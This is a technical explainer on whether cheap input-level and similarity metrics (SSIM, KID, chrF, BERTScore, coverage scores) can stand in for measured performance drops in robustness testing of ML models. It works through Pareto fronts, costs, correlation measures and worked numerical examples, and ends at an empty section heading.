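# Can input-level metrics replace measured performance drops in robustness testing?

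## What does a robustness test measure, and what would a proxy replace?

Robustness testing measures how much worse a machine-learning model performs when its inputs are altered in controlled ways. A tester takes a set of inputs with known correct answers, alters them by, for example, blurring photographs or adding typing errors to questions, then compares the model's score on the altered set with its score on the originals. Engineers test image classifiers, driving systems, language models and code generators in this way. Thorough tests take a lot of computation, because the number of possible alterations grows quickly and the model has to process every altered input. Testers have therefore looked for a proxy, a quantity that takes less computation and could replace the measured drop in performance. Some candidates measure how similar the altered input is to the original. Others measure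 the model's internal response or its apparent uncertainty, without checking whether its answers are right.

### Perturbations, severity levels and configurations

A perturbation is a controlled change to an input, such as blur or a typo, meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. For example, a photo of a dog should still be labeled "dog" after fog is added. The tester can therefore reuse the original labels instead of labeling the altered inputs again.

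The standard image example is ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The corruptions include Gaussian noise (as in low light), motion blur (as from a moving camera), frost and JPEG compression. Each type has five severity levels, which gives 75 altered versions of the whole image set. The usual scale has six levels, including 0 for no corruption.

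For text, *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) perturbs the prompts given to models that write computer code. One prompt is for a function that finds all words of at least four characters in a string. The typing-error perturbation, ButterFingers, turns it into "Wrihe a function to find all words which are ar leasy 4 characters long", and any programmer would still know what to write. Human annotators judged that over 90% of the perturbed prompts kept their meaning. A model that fails on one of the others is not obviously at fault. In the same prompt, for example, synonym substitution replaces "string" with "chain" and "are" with "equal".

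Real inputs often suffer several perturbations at once, so testers also need to test combinations. A configuration is one choice of severity level for each perturbation type, applied together to every test input. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) combines speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation, and represents each configuration as a list of four levels. For example, (0, 5, 0, 0) is glass blur alone at full strength, while (1, 5, 1, 1) adds the other three at low severity. Combinations need their own tests because perturbations can interact. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) gives the case of a lane-detection model that copes with fog and with motion blur separately but fails when both are present. If perturbations acted independently, there would be little need to run the combinations, because a model that answers correctly 90% of the time under one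 perturbation and 80% under another would be correct 72% of the time under both.

### Degradation and fidelity

Degradation is the fall in the model's task performance from the clean test set to the perturbed one. With θ for a configuration and ψ for the performance measure (accuracy, for instance), the *TESTNAV* definition is

δ(θ) = max(ψ(clean) − ψ(perturbed), 0).

The image classifier in that work gets 86.7% of the clean pictures right. If a configuration brought it down to 60%, δ would be 26.7 percentage points. Because δ cannot go below zero, a configuration that improves the score counts as causing no degradation. Wang and colleagues point out that a model may also fail on an original prompt and succeed on the perturbed one, which is arguably a kind of instability too, and they count changes in both directions in a separate measure. In δ, gains on some inputs offset losses on others.

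Testers measure a drop instead of just reporting accuracy on the perturbed set because a generally better model will usually score higher there without being any less sensitive to perturbation. Hendrycks and Dietterich found this when they compared AlexNet, an early image network, with the later ResNets. Errors on corrupted pictures fell a good deal, but so did errors on clean pictures, and the decline from clean to corrupted hardly changed. However, the drop can never exceed the clean score. One code generator in *TESTNAV* starts from 23.2% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, so its δ can be at most 23.2 points even if perturbation makes every answer wrong. Wang and colleagues divide the drop by the clean score for this reason, and Arif and colleagues rescale δ to run from 0 to 1.

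Fidelity is how closely the perturbed inputs resemble the originals:

ρ(θ) = φ(perturbed, clean),

where φ is a similarity score. For images, Arif and colleagues use SSIM, which compares each picture with its own original, and KID, which compares the two picture sets as wholes. For text and code they use chrF, which counts shared runs of characters, and BERTScore, which compares the representations that a language model gives to the words. KID grows as the sets move apart, so they reverse its sign, and a higher ρ always means a closer resemblance.

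A performance drop means little unless the tester also knows the fidelity of the changed inputs. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) use this reasoning to require that a vision model's decisions stay the same under image changes that don't affect people's decisions. They estimated the range of changes people tolerate from experiments with about 2,000 participants. On their scale of visual change, where 0 is no visible loss of quality and 1 is a complete loss, people tolerated artificial frost up to 0.84. If a model's accuracy falls within that range, the model is at fault, because the image still contained the information it needed.

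At high severity, a corruption can remove the information needed to recognise the object. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested 7,718 people on 14 corruptions and found that human accuracy falls slowly up to a turning point and then steeply. For noise, the steep fall begins at a visual change of about 0.8, beyond which most of what a person needs to recognise the object is gone. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a vision model's internal representations, leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C because the object is often no longer visible. A classifier's failure on such images is weak evidence of a defect, since it mostly reflects how degraded the images are. I think these failures still have some value, because Shen and colleagues also found that the three most robust networks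 beat people on heavy Gaussian noise, above a visual change of about 0.85, so the extreme range can still separate one model from another.

Severity levels cannot replace a fidelity score. Shen and colleagues found that the five fixed levels of ImageNet-C cover between 33% and 59% of the range of visual change, depending on the corruption. For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C has almost nothing below a visual change of 0.5, so even the mildest noise level is a heavy change, and level 1 is a different amount of change for noise than for brightness. The effect of a corruption also depends on the picture. Hu and colleagues note that the same brightening helps a dark picture and harms a bright one. However, the fidelity score only estimates resemblance. In *TestifAI*, Arif and colleagues show perturbed pictures that have equal KID, although only some are identifiable.

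### Weighing the two: Pareto dominance

Earlier measures combined performance with the size of the perturbation. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) plots accuracy against perturbation size and takes the area under the curve, counting only the part where accuracy stays above a threshold of usefulness. Its example is a machine that reads handwriting for mail sorting, which costs more than it saves once its error rate passes 5%. This method works when one number describes the size of the perturbation, but a configuration has four or more severity levels and there is no obvious way to add them up.

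Pareto dominance avoids the adding. One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on both degradation and fidelity and strictly better on one of them, where "good" means a large drop on inputs that still resemble the originals. Take three invented configurations:

- A has a degradation of 0.40 and a fidelity of 0.90.
- B has a degradation of 0.30 and a fidelity of 0.80.
- C has a degradation of 0.70 and a fidelity of 0.35.

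A dominates B because it does more damage while changing the inputs less, so a tester who already has A learns little from B. Neither A nor C dominates the other, because C does more damage but A changes the inputs less. The Pareto front is the set of configurations that no other configuration dominates, here A and C.

The front is a rather permissive shortlist. C stays on it, even though its inputs may be close to unrecognisable, because nothing else does as much damage at the same or higher fidelity. Arif and colleagues concede that the usefulness of the extreme points depends on the tester's goals.

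### What a complete test costs

A tester has to measure every configuration to know the front for certain. Four perturbation types at six levels each give 6⁴ = 1,296 configurations. With 10,000 test images, as in the *TESTNAV* image benchmark, that means 12.96 million inferences (runs of the model on one input). A fifth perturbation type would multiply that number by six, and all 15 types in ImageNet-C would give about 470 billion configurations. These counts assume that perturbations are applied in a fixed order. If noise before blur counts separately from blur before noise, three types at six levels give 916 configurations instead of 216.

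Measuring performance drops can take days even for a small model. *TestifAI* took about 47.3 hours to test RoBERTa, a language model of modest size, on 216 configurations of three text perturbations. The model's task was to judge whether pairs of questions mean the same thing. At that rate, 1,296 configurations would take about twelve days. Code generation requires more repetition because the strict measure in *TESTNAV* counts a problem as solved only if the model solves five randomly perturbed versions of it. For the 164 problems of HumanEval, the full set of 1,296 configurations therefore requires over a million generated programs, and the tester must run each one to see whether it works.

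Agents, meaning language models that work through a task in many steps by reading files and running commands, cost far more per test item. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives prices, retrieved in June 2026, for one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. They range from $715 to $935 for three frontier models. On a related benchmark that includes images, the most expensive of the three cost $2,270. One pass covers one configuration, so running SWE-bench Verified for all 1,296 would cost roughly $0.93 million to $1.21 million per model, assuming that perturbed tasks take as many steps as clean ones.

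Much of this comes from the number of model calls each attempt needs. In the agent robustness test in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026), 2,060 held-out attempts needed at least 17,267 model calls, an average of more than eight per attempt.

Testing can be less expensive. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of construction-finance tasks, puts the cost of running its 40 tasks five times at about $35 to $57 for two recent Claude models at list prices, and at $0.78 to $2.98 for models with openly available weights. Even 1,296 such sweeps would cost only about $1,000 to $3,900 for an open-weight model, which many teams could afford. The case for a proxy is strongest when the model is expensive, the benchmark is long or there are many perturbation types.

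### Two meanings of "input-level metric"

An input-level metric is a number computed from inputs, or from the model's response to them, without measuring the change in task performance. These metrics fall into two families that have little in common.

Similarity scores compare an altered input, or a set of them, with the original. Examples are SSIM, KID, chrF, BERTScore and the visual-change scale of Hu and colleagues. These scores don't depend on the tested model, so a robust classifier and a fragile one would get the same SSIM for the same blurred pictures.

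Coverage, uncertainty and surprise scores are computed from the tested model's activations (the values of its internal units) or its output probabilities. Coverage scores measure how much of the network's range of activity a set of inputs triggers; the usual ones are NAC, SNAC, KMNC and TKNC. DeepGini, an uncertainty score, is high when the model spreads its probability over several answers. The surprise scores LSA and DSA are high when an input produces activations unlike those from the training data.

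In *TESTNAV*, Arif and colleagues use "input-level" only for coverage, uncertainty and surprise scores. They call SSIM and the other similarity scores fidelity metrics, so their conclusion about input-level metrics does not directly apply to SSIM.

The two families also differ in what a tester needs. Similarity scores require the clean originals as well. The table compares both families with the measured drop.

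| Quantity | Tested model | Another model | Labels for the test inputs | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured drop (δ) | Yes | No | Yes, or unit tests for code | No |
| SSIM | No | No | No | No |
| KID | No | Yes, an image network | No | No |
| chrF | No | No | No | No |
| BERTScore | No | Yes, such as RoBERTa or CodeBERT | No | No |
| NAC, TKNC | Yes, activations | No | No | No |
| SNAC, KMNC | Yes, activations | No | No | Yes, for each unit's usual range |
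| DeepGini | Yes, output probabilities | No | No | No |
| LSA, DSA | Yes, activations | No | No | Yes |

The column for the tested model matters most, because coverage, uncertainty and surprise scores require running that model on every altered input, which is the main computation in measuring the drop. These scores remove the need for labels, but in a perturbation test the labels carry over from the clean set. Once a classifier has processed the altered pictures, computing its accuracy takes almost no extra work. The scores therefore make more sense for sorting new, unlabelled inputs than for replacing δ in such a test, unless checking the answers takes a lot of work.

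Similarity scores avoid running the tested model, but the tester still has to create the altered inputs, so the time saved depends on how long the model takes to run. In *TestifAI*, altering the pictures took 0.09 times as long as classifying them for a mid-sized image network, but 76.7 times as long for a tiny network that reads handwritten digits. Skipping the model would save almost no time with the digit network but nearly all the testing time with a large language model, provided that the scoring model behind BERTScore stays small.

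A similarity score also has the advantage of already supplying the fidelity half of the trade-off. If the tester defines ρ as SSIM, SSIM gives ρ by definition. The open question is whether the same score can also predict the likely performance drop, so that the tester doesn't have to run the model.

If fidelity were a perfect proxy, degradation would rise strictly as fidelity fell. Of any two configurations with different fidelity, the one with less faithful inputs would always show the larger drop, so neither would dominate the other and all 1,296 configurations would sit on the Pareto front. The fronts that Arif and colleagues computed hold between 12 and 30, so fidelity does not determine the drop exactly in their benchmarks. A small front is still compatible with a fairly strong correlation between the two.

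## How closely must a proxy follow the measured drop?

How closely a proxy must follow the measured drop depends on what the tester uses it for. Ranking perturbations by harm is the easiest use, and it lets a tester with a small budget run the worst ones first. Predicting the size of the drop is harder because the tester needs a figure in percentage points, for example to check that a classifier stays above 80% accuracy in fog. Finding the Pareto front is harder still because it depends on comparisons between particular configurations, and a proxy can get these wrong even if it gets most others right.

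A proxy that orders perturbations correctly may still misjudge their size. In robotics, where the usual proxy is a simulator, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares simulated tests of robot-control models with tests on real robots. It scores four kinds of change from 0 (the least damaging to a model) to 1 (the most damaging):

| Change | Real robots | REALM simulator | VLA-Arena simulator |
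|---|---|---|---|
| Visual appearance | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Wording of the instruction | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Position of objects | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

REALM ranks the changes in the same order as the real-robot tests, which is enough to decide what to test first, but it shows nearly twice the real effect of rewording. VLA-Arena gets the order wrong as well as the sizes, ranking moved objects as the most harmful change. The scores average only five models, with five real attempts for each combination of model, task and kind of change, so small differences between scores mean little.

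### Three correlation measures

Testers usually judge a proxy by its correlation with the measured drop. Pearson's r measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²),

where x is the proxy, y is the drop, and x̄ and ȳ are their means. It bears on predicting the size of the drop, but only once the tester has fitted the line on some measured drops. A proxy that always gives half the true drop has r = 1. Extreme points can also inflate r, as *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out for scores of machine-written text.

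Spearman's correlation is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of values, so it bears on ordering. Kendall's τ bears on ordering as well, but it works pair by pair. If the proxy and the drop agree on the order of P pairs and disagree on Q, then

τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q).

A τ of 0.8 therefore means that the proxy orders 90% of pairs correctly. This formula assumes no ties. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) uses a version that adjusts for them.

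None of the three was designed to find a Pareto front, and a proxy can score high on any of them and still miss the most important failure.

### Six invented configurations

The following numbers are invented. Dissimilarity is 1 − ρ, and the tester hopes to use it as a proxy for δ.

| Configuration | Fidelity ρ | Dissimilarity | Degradation δ | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Yes |
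| B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.04 | Yes |
| C | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.30 | Yes |
| D | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | No, C dominates it |
| E | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | Yes |
| F | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Yes |

Dissimilarity looks like an excellent proxy here. It puts 14 of the 15 pairs in the right order, which gives it a Spearman correlation of 0.94 and a Kendall correlation of 0.87 with the drop. The exception is C and D, where C has the lower dissimilarity but a drop three times as large as D's.

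Testers want to find failures like C, which lowers the model's performance by 0.30 on inputs that still closely resemble the originals. E lowers it slightly more, but only with far heavier changes. A tester who ran the configurations from most to least dissimilar would reach C fourth, and would miss it if they could run only three.

Pearson's r is lower, at 0.82. The fitted line predicts a drop of 0.12 for C and 0.29 for D, missing each by nearly 0.2, but it comes within 0.1 for the other four. The value of r also depends heavily on F. Without F, r falls to 0.58, while Spearman's correlation falls only to 0.90.

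Rank correlations ignore how far apart the misordered drops are. If dissimilarity had swapped A and B instead of C and D, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations would be the same, although confusing drops of 0.02 and 0.04 hardly matters. The robot comparison therefore also reports the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which weights each wrongly ordered pair by the real difference between the two items, takes the worst error for each item and averages these errors across items. For the six configurations, MMRV is 0.067 with C and D swapped and 0.007 with A and B swapped. It is a better guide than a rank correlation to how badly a proxy could mislead a tester, but computing it requires the measured drops.

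### Why the useful failures are departures from the trend

If the drop always rose strictly as fidelity fell, no configuration would dominate another, so all of them would be on the front. The same is true in databases, where the front is called a skyline. If two desirable qualities are perfectly opposed, every record belongs to the skyline (Bhattacharya and Teja, 2012, *Aggregate Skyline Join Queries*).

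In the example, D is off the front only because C breaks the strict trend. If C's drop were 0.07, the trend would hold and all six configurations would be on the front.

Without ties, the pairs that lower Kendall's τ are exactly those in which one configuration dominates the other. When dissimilarity puts a pair in the wrong order, one configuration is both more faithful and more damaging, which is the definition of dominance. If τ were perfect, no configuration would dominate another, so the front would contain every configuration and be useless as a shortlist.

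If a tester uses a similarity score to measure fidelity and its opposite, dissimilarity, to replace δ, any gain in one objective is a loss in the other. The computed front then contains every configuration, so it does not help the tester choose among them. Configuration C deserves attention because its drop is 0.18 above the fitted line, and that excess is the part of the drop that the line cannot predict from dissimilarity.

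A, B and F are on the front but are not departures in this sense. A and B are there because few or no configurations are as faithful, and F because none does as much damage. But the front is shorter than the full list only because some configurations break the trend, and the members that stand out are those that break it furthest in the harmful direction. A proxy can find these only if it separates configurations of similar fidelity. Its overall correlation with the drop can be high even if it fails to do this, so a more informative test is its correlation with the drop among configurations with about the same ρ.

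### Small fronts and strong correlations

The front can be small even when the correlation is strong, because one dominating configuration is enough to exclude another from the front. The 1,296 configurations of a four-perturbation test form 839,160 pairs. For the front to contain only 30 configurations, each of the other 1,266 must be dominated, which takes at least 1,266 wrongly ordered pairs, or 0.15% of the total. Kendall's τ could still be as high as 0.997.

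The theory of records gives a more typical case than this extreme one. If the tester sorts the configurations from most to least faithful, a configuration is on the front when its drop is a record, meaning it exceeds every drop before it. *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend* (Franke, Wergen and Krug, 2010) studies the same problem for climate data and evolution. With no trend, the nth value has a 1/n chance of being a record, so n values contain about ln n + 0.577 records on average, or about 8 for 1,296 configurations.

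They also give an exact formula for a steady trend of c per step plus random noise, when the noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a hump with a longer upper tail). The chance of a record at step n is then (1 − e⁻ᶜ) / (1 − e⁻ⁿᶜ), with c in units of the noise's scale. Adding this up over 1,296 steps, and choosing c to produce a given Pearson correlation between position and drop, gives the expected size of the front:

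| Correlation between lost fidelity and drop | Expected front, of 1,296 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 15 |
| 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 35 |
| 0.999 | 99 |
| 1 | 1,296 |

Almost all of the change comes at the highest correlations. In this model, the fronts of 12 to 30 that Arif and colleagues found would fit correlations from about 0.81 to 0.985, although the same sizes could arise in other ways. Díaz and Golin (2018) show in *Smoothed Analysis of the Expected Number of Maximal Points in Two Dimensions* that the shape of the cloud of points also matters. Points spread evenly over a square or a disc have zero correlation, but the expected front grows like ln n for the square and much faster, like √n, for the disc. Noise can enlarge the square's front and shrink the disc's.

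Small test sets also limit how many configurations the front can contain. The code generator that Arif and colleagues tested on HumanEval solves 38 of the 164 clean problems, so its drop can only be a whole number of problems from 0 to 38. If two configurations have equal drops, the more faithful one dominates. The front can therefore have at most 39 members, however well fidelity tracks the drop, unless some configurations tie on both drop and fidelity.

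The size of the Pareto front still gives some indication of how closely a proxy tracks the measured drop. On artificial search problems, *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes* (2012) found that correlation between the objectives changed the front's size by several orders of magnitude, and that fronts were largest where the objectives conflicted most. But a tester who wants to know how well the proxy tracks the drop should measure their correlation directly.

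### Pooling perturbation types

A single correlation over all perturbation types can hide a strong relation within each type. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that noise at dissimilarities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 causes performance drops of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, while brightening at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 causes drops of 0.02, 0.12 and 0.22. The correlation is perfect within each type but −0.61 over all six points, because brightening changes the pictures more and harms the model less.

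This is Simpson's paradox, which *The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning* (2022) describes as a trend within several groups that vanishes or reverses when the groups are combined. Pooling can also create a correlation that no group has. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tests language models' predictions on artificial student data in which hours of study and grades correlate at 0.63 overall but at about −0.96 within each group. Pooling perturbation types could likewise create a correlation between dissimilarity and performance drop if one type had low values of both and another had high values of both, even if the two were unrelated as severity increased within each type.

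The relevant figure depends on the decision. A tester choosing between noise and blur needs a proxy that follows the measured drop across corruption types, while a tester choosing a severity for blur needs one that follows it within blur. Neither can tell from the pooled figure alone whether the proxy is suitable.

Averaging over inputs has a similar effect. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* reports that the correlation between human ratings and BLEU, a word-overlap score for translations, is above 0.9 for whole translation systems but below 0.5 for single segments. A similarity score that tracks each configuration's average drop may likewise be poor at identifying the individual inputs on which the model fails.

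### Narrow ranges of severity

Correlations are usually higher over a wide range, because the easy comparisons count as much as the hard ones. Almost any score ranks level 5 noise as worse than level 1. In the six-configuration example, keeping only C, D and E lowers Spearman's correlation from 0.94 to 0.50, although no measurement has changed.

Deutsch and colleagues measured this effect in scores for automatic summaries. Over all pairs of summarising systems in one dataset, BERTScore had a Kendall correlation of 0.77 with human judgments. Among the 20% of pairs with the closest scores, the correlation was 0.42. That dataset has only 16 systems, so the closest 20% is about 24 pairs and the exact values are uncertain, but the fall is large. For ROUGE, which counts words shared with a human-written summary, they looked at pairs at most 0.5 points apart, because that is the average improvement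 that papers report. The correlation for these pairs was 0.08 in one dataset and 0.0 in the other.

Robustness testers face the same difficulty whenever they restrict the test to inputs that people can still recognise, because doing so removes the extreme configurations that keep the correlation high.

### Sampling noise

The measured drop is an estimate, and its noise limits how strongly even a perfect proxy could correlate with it. A score of p on n test items has a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/n). This is 0.9 percentage points for the question-pair model in *TESTNAV*, which gets 91.2% of 1,000 items right, and 3.3 points for the code generator, which gets 23.2% of 164 problems right.

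Suppose the true drops vary across configurations with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each measurement adds independent noise of either size. A proxy that matched the true drops perfectly would then have a correlation of about 0.98 with the measured drops in the first case and 0.83 in the second. Noise usually lowers the correlation by less than this, because the tester uses the same items before and after perturbation and part of the error cancels. If five of the 164 problems go from solved to unsolved and none go the other way, the drop is 3.0 points with a standard error of about 1.3.

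Deutsch and colleagues found a similar ceiling in human judgments. When they ranked the same systems twice from random samples of about 100 judged summaries, the two rankings agreed with a Kendall correlation of at most 0.8 to 0.85. A proxy's correlation can be even more uncertain. For one version of ROUGE, the 95% interval ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so the score could be useless or very good.

Noise also affects which configurations reach the front. A configuration is on the front if its measured drop is larger than that of every more faithful configuration. Some will meet this condition partly by luck, so the drops on a measured front tend to be overestimates. The front has few members, so a tester can check this with little extra computation by measuring them again on fresh inputs.

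## How do similarity scores work, and do they track meaning?

Researchers designed most similarity scores to grade compressed pictures, generated pictures or machine translations. A robustness tester who uses one to measure fidelity also needs to know whether the original label is still right for the altered input. But a picture can score high after losing the object its label names, and a sentence can score high after its meaning has reversed.

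### SSIM

SSIM (structural similarity), which dates from 2004, compares the original and the altered picture in small windows and averages the results. For a window x in the original and the same window y in the altered picture, Akbiyik (2019), in *Data Augmentation in Training CNNs*, gives the formula as

SSIM = (2μxμy + C₁)(2σxy + C₂) / ((μx² + μy² + C₁)(σx² + σy² + C₂)),

where μ is a window's mean brightness, σ² is its variance and σxy is the covariance, which is high when the two windows are light and dark in the same places. The constants C₁ and C₂ keep the score stable when a window is dark or flat. For brightness values from 0 to 255, their usual values are about 6.5 and 58.5.

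Take a window with a mean of 100 and a variance of 400. Adding 50 to every pixel raises the mean to 150 but leaves the variance and covariance at 400, so only the brightness terms matter:

SSIM = (2 × 100 × 150 + 6.5) / (100² + 150² + 6.5) ≈ 0.92.

Independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 leaves the mean at 100 and the covariance at 400, but it doubles the altered window's variance to 800:

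SSIM = (2 × 400 + 58.5) / (400 + 800 + 58.5) ≈ 0.68.

The table adds three more changes to the same window, along with the root-mean-square (RMS) pixel distance, the typical size of the change per pixel.

| Change to the window | SSIM | RMS distance |
|---|---|---|
| Add 50 to every pixel | 0.92 | 50 |
| Add noise of standard deviation 20 | 0.68 | 20 |
| Shift a fine random texture by one pixel | 0.07 | 28 |
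| Swap light and dark around the mean | −0.86 | 40 |
| Replace everything with black | 0.00 | 102 |

RMS distance and SSIM rank the first two changes in opposite orders. Brightening changes every pixel's value by a large amount but keeps every edge, while the noise makes smaller changes that partly cover the pattern.

A person would hardly notice that the texture has shifted by one pixel, but its SSIM is only 0.07 because SSIM compares pixels at the same position in both pictures, and these no longer match after the shift. That value assumes that neighbouring pixels are uncorrelated. If their correlation is 0.5, SSIM is 0.53. SSIM can also be negative, as it is for the swapped window, although Akbiyik gives its range as 0 to 1.

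### LPIPS

LPIPS compares how an image network responds to the two pictures. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, define it as

d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1/HₗWₗ) Σₕᵥ ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗₕᵥ − ŷ⁰ₗₕᵥ)‖².

For each picture, the network produces a list of activations at each layer l and position (h, v), with one activation for each visual pattern it has learned to detect. LPIPS scales the two pictures' lists to unit length (the ŷ terms), subtracts one from the other, multiplies each entry by a weight w and adds up the squares. It then averages over the Hₗ × Wₗ positions in each layer and adds up the layers. Identical pictures have a distance of 0, and higher values mean less similar pictures.

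For example, suppose a position has two activations, (3, 0) in the original picture and (4, 3) in the altered one. Scaling each pair to length one gives (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). With both weights set to 1, the squared distance is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40. If the altered activations were (1.5, 0) instead, the distance would be 0, because the scaling removes differences in overall strength.

Zhang and colleagues compared these distances with human judgements of small image patches, 64 pixels on each side. People saw an original patch with two distorted versions and chose the one closer to the original. Distances from three ordinary image classifiers matched individual choices 67.0% to 68.9% of the time. SSIM matched 63.1% of the time, no better than plain pixel distance at 63.2%. People agreed with each other 73.9% of the time and guessing gives 50%, so the best classifier closed about 79% of the gap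 between guessing and human agreement, and SSIM about 55%.

Zhang and colleagues chose small patches partly to reduce the influence of a picture's content on the judgements. Their results therefore support LPIPS as a measure of visual resemblance, but they don't show whether people can still recognise the object.

### KID

KID compares two sets of pictures without pairing them. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, introduced it for evaluating image generators, whose pictures have no originals to pair with. KID passes every picture through Inception, an image classifier, and keeps a list of 2,048 activations for each. It then compares the lists with a polynomial kernel,

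k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³,

where d is 2,048. The score is the squared maximum mean discrepancy between the sets:

KID = mean k within the clean set + mean k within the altered set − 2 × mean k between the sets.

With a single activation (d = 1), this reduces to

KID = 3(Δm₁)² + 3(Δm₂)² + (Δm₃)²,

where the three differences are between the sets' average values, average squares and average cubes. Suppose that the activation is 0 for half the clean pictures and 2 for the other half. If a perturbation adds 1 to every activation, the average value goes from 1 to 2, the average square from 2 to 5 and the average cube from 4 to 14. KID is then 3 + 27 + 100 = 130.

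If the perturbation instead turns every 0 into a 2 and every 2 into a 0, KID is zero, because every picture has changed but the set still has the same activations. Different sets can also score zero if these averages are the same for both, since the cubic kernel compares only these averages. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026) therefore warns that a low KID does not prove that two sets match.

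KID also has sampling noise. The standard estimate leaves out comparisons of a picture with itself, which removes bias but allows slightly negative values when the sets are close. In *APEX* (2026), Gallegati, Bianchini and colleagues degraded pictures from six collections and checked whether KID exceeded the values that arise between two clean samples. With 1,000 pictures, it did for 89.4% of the degradations, and for 83.3% of those in a collection of everyday scenes. KID can therefore be near zero even when there is a real but mild change.

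### chrF

Maja Popović introduced chrF in 2015 for scoring machine translations. It counts runs of one to six characters, usually ignoring spaces. Precision P is the share of runs in the altered text that also occur in the original, and recall R is the share of runs in the original that survive in the altered text. The score averages each over the six lengths and combines them:

chrF = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R).

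With the common choice β = 2, recall counts more than precision. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Inserting "not" before "safe" in "The drug is safe for children" reverses the sentence's meaning but lengthens it only from 24 letters to 27. All 24 original letters remain, as do 22 of the 23 two-letter sequences and 20 of the 22 three-letter sequences, down to 14 of the 19 six-letter sequences. Across the six lengths, recall averages 0.88 and precision 0.77, so chrF is 0.85.

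The table compares this with three other changes. The last two alter the *ReCode* prompt from the first section, "Write a function to find all words which are at least 4 characters long".

| Altered text | chrF | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| "The drug is not safe for children" | 0.85 | No |
| "The medicine is safe for kids" | 0.39 | Yes, nearly |
| Prompt with three typing errors ("Wrihe", "ar", "leasy") | 0.82 | Yes |
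| Prompt with "5" in place of "4" | 0.94 | No |

In both pairs, the text with the changed meaning has the higher score. The one-digit change matters especially when testing code generators, because a model that correctly follows the new prompt will write a program that fails the original unit tests.

### BERTScore

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, replaced exact matching of words with a comparison of embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) in its context. For each token in one text, BERTScore finds the most similar token in the other. If x holds the original's embeddings and x̂ the altered text's, all scaled to length one, then

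P = (1/|x̂|) Σⱼ maxᵢ (xᵢ · x̂ⱼ),

R = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · x̂ⱼ),

F = 2PR / (P + R).

The matching is greedy, meaning each token is paired with its best match even if another token is already paired with it. Synonyms can match, so the paraphrase about medicine and kids should score much higher here than under chrF.

The inserted "not" is only one of seven tokens. Suppose, with invented values, that each of the six original words has a similarity of 0.95 with its counterpart and that "not" has a best match of 0.60. Precision is (6 × 0.95 + 0.60) / 7 = 0.90, recall is 0.95 and F is 0.92. Even if "not" matched nothing, F would be 0.88. The embedding of "safe" may also shift when "not" comes before it, because the embeddings depend on context. If the similarity for "safe" fell to 0.70, with "not" still at 0.60, F would be 0.89. In a prompt of 100 tokens, each token contributes only about 1%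 of the precision, so a single negation would barely change the score.

Raw BERTScores often lie in a narrow band near the top of the scale, so users may rescale them using a baseline b, the typical score of unrelated sentences. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the rescaled precision as (P − b)/(1 − b) and rescales recall, R, the same way. With a baseline of 0.85, a raw score of 0.925 becomes 0.50. Rescaling makes scores easier to read but doesn't change their order, so if a sentence with reversed meaning scored above a harmless paraphrase before rescaling, it still does afterward.

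In the original evaluation, BERTScore matched human judgements more closely than earlier scores did, across the outputs of 363 translation and image-captioning systems. Zhang and colleagues also found that it outperformed earlier scores on sentence pairs that make paraphrases hard to detect. Both results only compare BERTScore with weaker scores, so they don't establish that a high BERTScore means the same answer is still correct.

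Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) measured preserved meaning more directly in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. They asked people to rate how much of a sentence's meaning survived perturbations designed to confuse translation systems, and compared the ratings with three automatic scores. chrF matched these ratings more closely than BLEU and METEOR, which both work mainly on whole words. The comparison did not include BERTScore.

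This result fits the examples above. When a perturbation garbles letters or swaps words at random, more changed characters usually mean more lost meaning, and chrF measures the amount of change quite well. chrF fails when a small edit changes the meaning a lot, as with negations and numbers. A tester can reasonably use it to compare levels of typing errors, but it is unlikely to show when an automatic rewriter has dropped a "not".

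### Range and cost

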